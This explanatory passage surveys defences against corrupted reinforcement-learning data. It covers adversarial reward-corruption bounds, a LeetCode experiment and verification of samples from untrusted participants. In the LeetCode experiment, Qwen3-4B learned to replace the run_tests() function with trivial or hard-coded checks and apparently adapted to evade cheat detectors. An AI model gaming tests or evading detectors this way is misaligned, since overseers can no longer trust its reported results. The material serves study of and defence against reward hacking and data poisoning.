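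The filters described so far have little theory on how much bad data they can tolerate. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves such limits against a deliberate attacker who knows the algorithm, watches all the training and may replace any rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of the episodes.

No algorithm can fully overcome such an attacker, even with unlimited data. For any algorithm, there is a task on which it has at least a one-in-four chance of ending up with a policy that falls short of the best one by

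ε / (2(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. When average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is ε/2 as a share of that maximum. For 1% corruption, it is 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved guarantees for two algorithms. If the attacker can only use rewards between 0 and 1, the natural policy gradient, an existing algorithm, has a shortfall of order √ε without any filtering. If the false rewards can be arbitrarily large, their filtered policy gradient has a shortfall of order ε^(1/4). Halving this second bound would require a sixteenfold reduction in corruption.

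The natural policy gradient finds its update by regression, predicting each action's return from a list of its features. The filtered version makes this regression robust with an existing algorithm called SEVER:

1. Fit the regression to all the samples.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample's squared error and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each sample by its squared component in that direction.
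4. If the average score is too high, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove the samples at or above it, and repeat.

The guarantee assumes that returns are linear in known features, there are few possible actions, and clean rewards have limited variance. Training must also start from situations varied enough to cover those the best policy would visit. The corrupted share must be below a fixed limit, though the algorithm doesn't need that share as an input. The uncorrupted episodes must come from the current policy, so the theorem doesn't cover an archive where every sample comes from another source.

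The experiments used six simulated robot tasks and neural networks, which don't satisfy all these assumptions. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker reversed the rewards and multiplied them by a constant of up to 64. Under the strongest attack, ordinary training failed on every task, while the filtered version performed as well as ordinary training does on clean data. With a multiplier of 100, the average reward is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 times the true one, so its sign is reversed, and ordinary training taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards.

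Large false rewards are also the easiest to detect. On a humanoid robot, the filter removed more of the corrupted data as the attack got stronger. Ordinary training worked without the filter at multipliers of up to 4.

With rewards of 0 and 1, bad samples may not stand out. An outlier test also cannot distinguish a rare success from a rare failure. On a question that the learner nearly always gets wrong, the unusual gradient may come from the right answer. If most of the data is bad, bad samples determine what counts as normal.

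Applying the test to a large language model would also take a lot of memory and time, which Zhang and colleagues identify as an open problem. Storing separate gradients for 1,000 answers from an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per number.

### Removing detected cheating

If the learner finds a way to cheat, the reward alone can't identify the bad samples, so the trainer needs a separate detector. *Steering RL Training* tests this with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The researchers deliberately left a loophole in the environment. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, and the model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name.

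Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it learned to exploit this loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. Some of the replacement functions did nothing, and others checked only a few cases with hard-coded answers.

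The researchers compared two ways of handling a flagged answer. Screening removed it from the update, while a penalty subtracted 3 points, the full reward for a correct solution. With a perfect detector, cheating fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

Even perfect screening left some cheating, because removing a sample doesn't discourage the behavior in it. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests weren't flagged, so they kept earning rewards, and replacing tests became more common.

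#### When the detector makes mistakes

Penalties were also better at preventing cheating when the detector was imperfect. Across all the runs with detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. This is because screening encourages cheating on average unless the detector catches every case, since a caught cheat has no effect and a missed one gets a good reward. With a penalty, the caught cases can outweigh the missed ones.

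The penalty has to be large enough for this. In one failed run, the detector was right 90% of the time. An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and an undetected cheat earned 3.5. After the 3-point penalty, the average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

so cheating still paid better than an honest failure. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. In general, if the detector catches a share c of the cheats, the penalty has to exceed 3/c. At 90% this is 3.3 points, and at 70% it is 4.3.

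Larger penalties also punish honest answers more when the detector flags them by mistake. The model gets one reward for its whole answer, so it may learn to avoid harmless parts of its code. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

Screening also gets less effective as cheating spreads, because of the base-rate effect described earlier. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of cheats and 90% of honest successes. Cheats make up 10% of the rewarded answers left after screening if they were as common as honest successes beforehand, but 64% if they were sixteen times as common. The batch also becomes much smaller, so each missed cheat has more influence. The researchers saw this in a run where screening removed more than half of the answers.

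Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a detector prevented cheating. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations was about 80% accurate during training, but with a penalty it prevented cheating in all three runs. The otherwise perfect detector with 10% random errors failed to prevent it in one of three. A language model judge was only about 50% accurate but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats. With a penalty, it offered some protection, although the model learned much less about programming. With screening instead, two of the judge's three runs ended in cheating.

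The learner may also have adapted to the detectors. In runs where cheating spread, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made more mistakes. This evidence is only suggestive, because most conditions had three runs and their outcomes varied widely.

### Checking samples from untrusted computers

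Another kind of detector can test whether an answer came from the right model. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) develops one for Reliquary, an open network that pays strangers to generate training data. Participants may use outdated model weights or low-precision arithmetic, and they could lie about the probabilities used to compute importance weights.

The method uses a standard way to sample from a softmax, which adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability. Reliquary fixes the random numbers in advance for every position, so the choice of token after a given text depends only on the model. The trainer can then recompute which token the current learner would have chosen after the same text.

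An answer enters training only if it passes three tests:

- The participant's token matches the trainer's choice in at least 90% of the positions where the learner isn't almost certain of the next token.
- At every position, the total for the participant's token is at most 8 below that of the trainer's choice.
- For the token that ends the answer, the difference is at most 1.

The trainer also rejects a whole group of answers if its combined match rate is below 90% or any answer's rate is below 50%.

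Fanucci and El Hassani describe these thresholds as provisional because they calibrated them at only one learning rate. When they raised that rate 2.5-fold and used weights four steps old, honest answers to programming tasks began to fail. They also lowered the match requirement from 95% to 90% to allow for delays, although the stricter requirement would have caught more low-quality generation.

Honest participants using standard 16-bit arithmetic matched the trainer about 98.6% of the time. Models compressed to 8-bit weights matched 96.3% to 97.0% of the time and passed, while 4-bit models matched about 85.5% and failed. The broken generator from the multiplication example would match only 10% of the time, because that is how often the learner chooses 92. The trainer could reject it without knowing the generator's probabilities.

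#### Why filtering single tokens made things worse

Accepted answers still contain some tokens the learner wouldn't have generated. In one test, dropping just those tokens increased the bias towards the sampler from 69,000 to 244,000 in the paper's units. The probability of a mismatch depends on the token's probability, so the remaining tokens are no longer a fair sample from the learner.

Fanucci and El Hassani instead replace the mismatched token with the trainer's choice as the training target, but keep the participant's text as context. Each target is then a proper sample from the learner, given the preceding text. The text and its reward still come from the participant, so the update is still somewhat biased.

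The admission tests bring back some bias, because whether an answer passes depends on the same random numbers as its targets. The bias can't exceed the share of excluded answers multiplied by the average size of their gradients. In the main run, the tests excluded 1.46% of individual answers, and group rejection removed at most another 1.0%. Fanucci and El Hassani didn't measure the bias directly.

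That run trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 158 updates on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. The tests stopped one broken or dishonest participant, whose match rates fell as low as 58%. The model's scores rose on all eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, its score rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. There was no comparison run without the tests, so these gains don't measure the tests' effect.

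Smaller experiments compared substitution against no correction. With a strong mismatch and a high learning rate, a two-billion-parameter model collapsed after 41 and 44 steps without correction but stayed stable with substitution. But with a realistic 8-bit sampler and only 120 steps, the uncorrected model didn't collapse and earned about 0.05 more reward than the model with substitution.

### Errors that pass the filter

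A filter that relies on a flawed reward repeats the reward's errors. RAFT and WAPO train on answers that score well. If 90% of the data is bad and a language model checks the answers, most of the answers they train on could be bad, by the earlier base-rate formula. Dropping prompts whose answers are all wrong has a similar weakness, because a single false positive keeps such a prompt in the batch.

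DeepSeek's filter tests only answers with negative advantages, so it never removes a bad answer that received a good reward, however far that answer is from the learner's policy. The importance ratio may still reduce the answer's weight. PF-PPO is most likely to keep a bad answer if the reward model ranks it first.

Reliquary's match tests don't use the reward, so they are unaffected by grading errors but can't measure quality. If the learner has found an exploit, an honest participant running the same model will reproduce it and pass every test. Catching the exploit requires evidence other than the reward and the sampling probabilities, such as the detectors in the LeetCode experiment, and the learner may find answers that those detectors miss.
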